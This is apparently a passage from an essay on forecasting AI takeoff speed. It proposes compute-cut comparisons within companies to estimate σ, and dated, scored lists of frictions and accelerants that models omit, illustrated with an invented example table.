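We would learn very little about σ from halving compute, because quite different values give results only a few points apart. We would learn much more from a 90% cut. It would also imitate part of a takeoff, because a lab with a tenth of the compute has the same ratio of researchers to chips as one with ten times the researchers. If returns to scale are constant and no work is duplicated, each value in the last column is ten times the value in the column before it.

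Recent shortages, including the one that followed OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, haven't provided such a clean test. West Virginia University's newsletter *From the AI Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic rationed access to Claude in the summer of 2026 because it ran out of compute. If Anthropic did this to protect its research, the shortage fell on customers and its research may not have been affected.

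A better test would compare teams within one company. If a security rule suddenly took most of the chips away from some teams but not others, the company could compare how quickly each group made training more efficient. It should keep measuring for months, because researchers might cope badly in the first week but later find experiments that need fewer chips. It should also keep measuring after the chips return, in case researchers used the shortage to plan work that then made them faster.

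A pause in large training runs can show whether speeding up training alone would bring models out sooner, though it doesn't give a value for σ. If a four-week pause delays the next model by four weeks, training was on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines the finishing date. If the delay is only one week, other work was also holding up the release.

AI companies could run these comparisons now, and an outside evaluator with enough access, such as METR, could check them. The AI Futures Project could publish predictions before the next shortage, because its updated model can estimate the effects of policies that reduce compute. Outsiders lack data on each team's chips, staff and results, and on compute's share of research costs.

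If compute had been about half of costs, and research continued at a third of its old pace or better after a lasting 90% cut in compute, that would count against a very low ceiling on AI research. A fall to about a tenth of the old pace would count equally against the view that better experiments can replace chips. Researchers might do worse in a sudden shortage than in one they had years to prepare for, so the low result would be better evidence about a fast takeoff than a slow one.

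### A dated list of omissions

Forecasters could also write down the frictions and accelerants they expect, with a size and a date for each, and have someone score the list later. In the invented one-year example below, a figure of 0.80 means that the omitted factor slows progress to 80% of the pace the model predicts.

| Omission | Predicted effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for electricity connections | 0.80 | 0.80 |
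| Shortage of training data | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| AI's help with chip design | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| All three multiplied | 0.90 | 0.59 |

Suppose that progress over the year was 70% of what the model predicted. The listed omissions account for a factor of 0.59, which leaves 0.70/0.59, or about 1.19, for everything else. Things that nobody listed would therefore have made progress 19% faster. This remainder matters because people may find delays easier to name in advance than inventions, and a score that covered only the listed items would miss that bias.

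The remainder could also be above one because the frictions overlapped. If data were scarce during the same months that a data centre had no electricity, multiplying the two effects would overstate their combined effect. Each entry should therefore list which stage of research it affects and when.

The August update from the AI Futures Project begins such a list. Eli Lifland expects data shortages to delay automated coding a little, and expects the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy to speed up the takeoff that follows. Brendan Halstead allows a 25% chance that steps that must happen in sequence make takeoff last at least six months. To account for faster chip production, he also gives equal probability to four options: capping takeoff at two, five or ten years, or leaving it uncapped.

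Halstead's two adjustments mostly affect different simulations. A three-month takeoff has a 25% chance of lengthening to six months, while an eight-year takeoff shortens to 5.75 years on average. Together, they narrow the forecast, whereas Davidson's adjustments to his own model widened it. A list that recorded only whether each factor made takeoff faster or slower would not show this difference.

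The State of AI Report offers a precedent for scoring forecasts in public. It has graded 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. A list of omissions would need a finer score that records how far off each forecast was and in which direction, since the aim is to find the direction of the net bias. The Forecasting Research Institute would be a natural organiser, because its expert panel has already forecast METR's measurements and the factors that might enable or block human-level AI, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

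Measured effects would be the hardest data to get. A company can record how long finished chips waited for electricity, but it would have to estimate how much sooner its next model would have arrived without the wait. Both sides should agree on the estimation method before they see the results.

Deliberate slowdowns should be recorded separately. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered pause wouldn't count as an error in its model. The pause would still delay the real takeoff, so anyone forecasting actual dates would need to include it.

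A few years of lists could then change minds in either direction. If the listed frictions were about as large as expected but the remainder stayed well above one, people who expect slow growth would have underestimated the accelerants they couldn't name. If the remainder stayed below one after everyone had listed the delays they could think of, the models would probably still be missing frictions.
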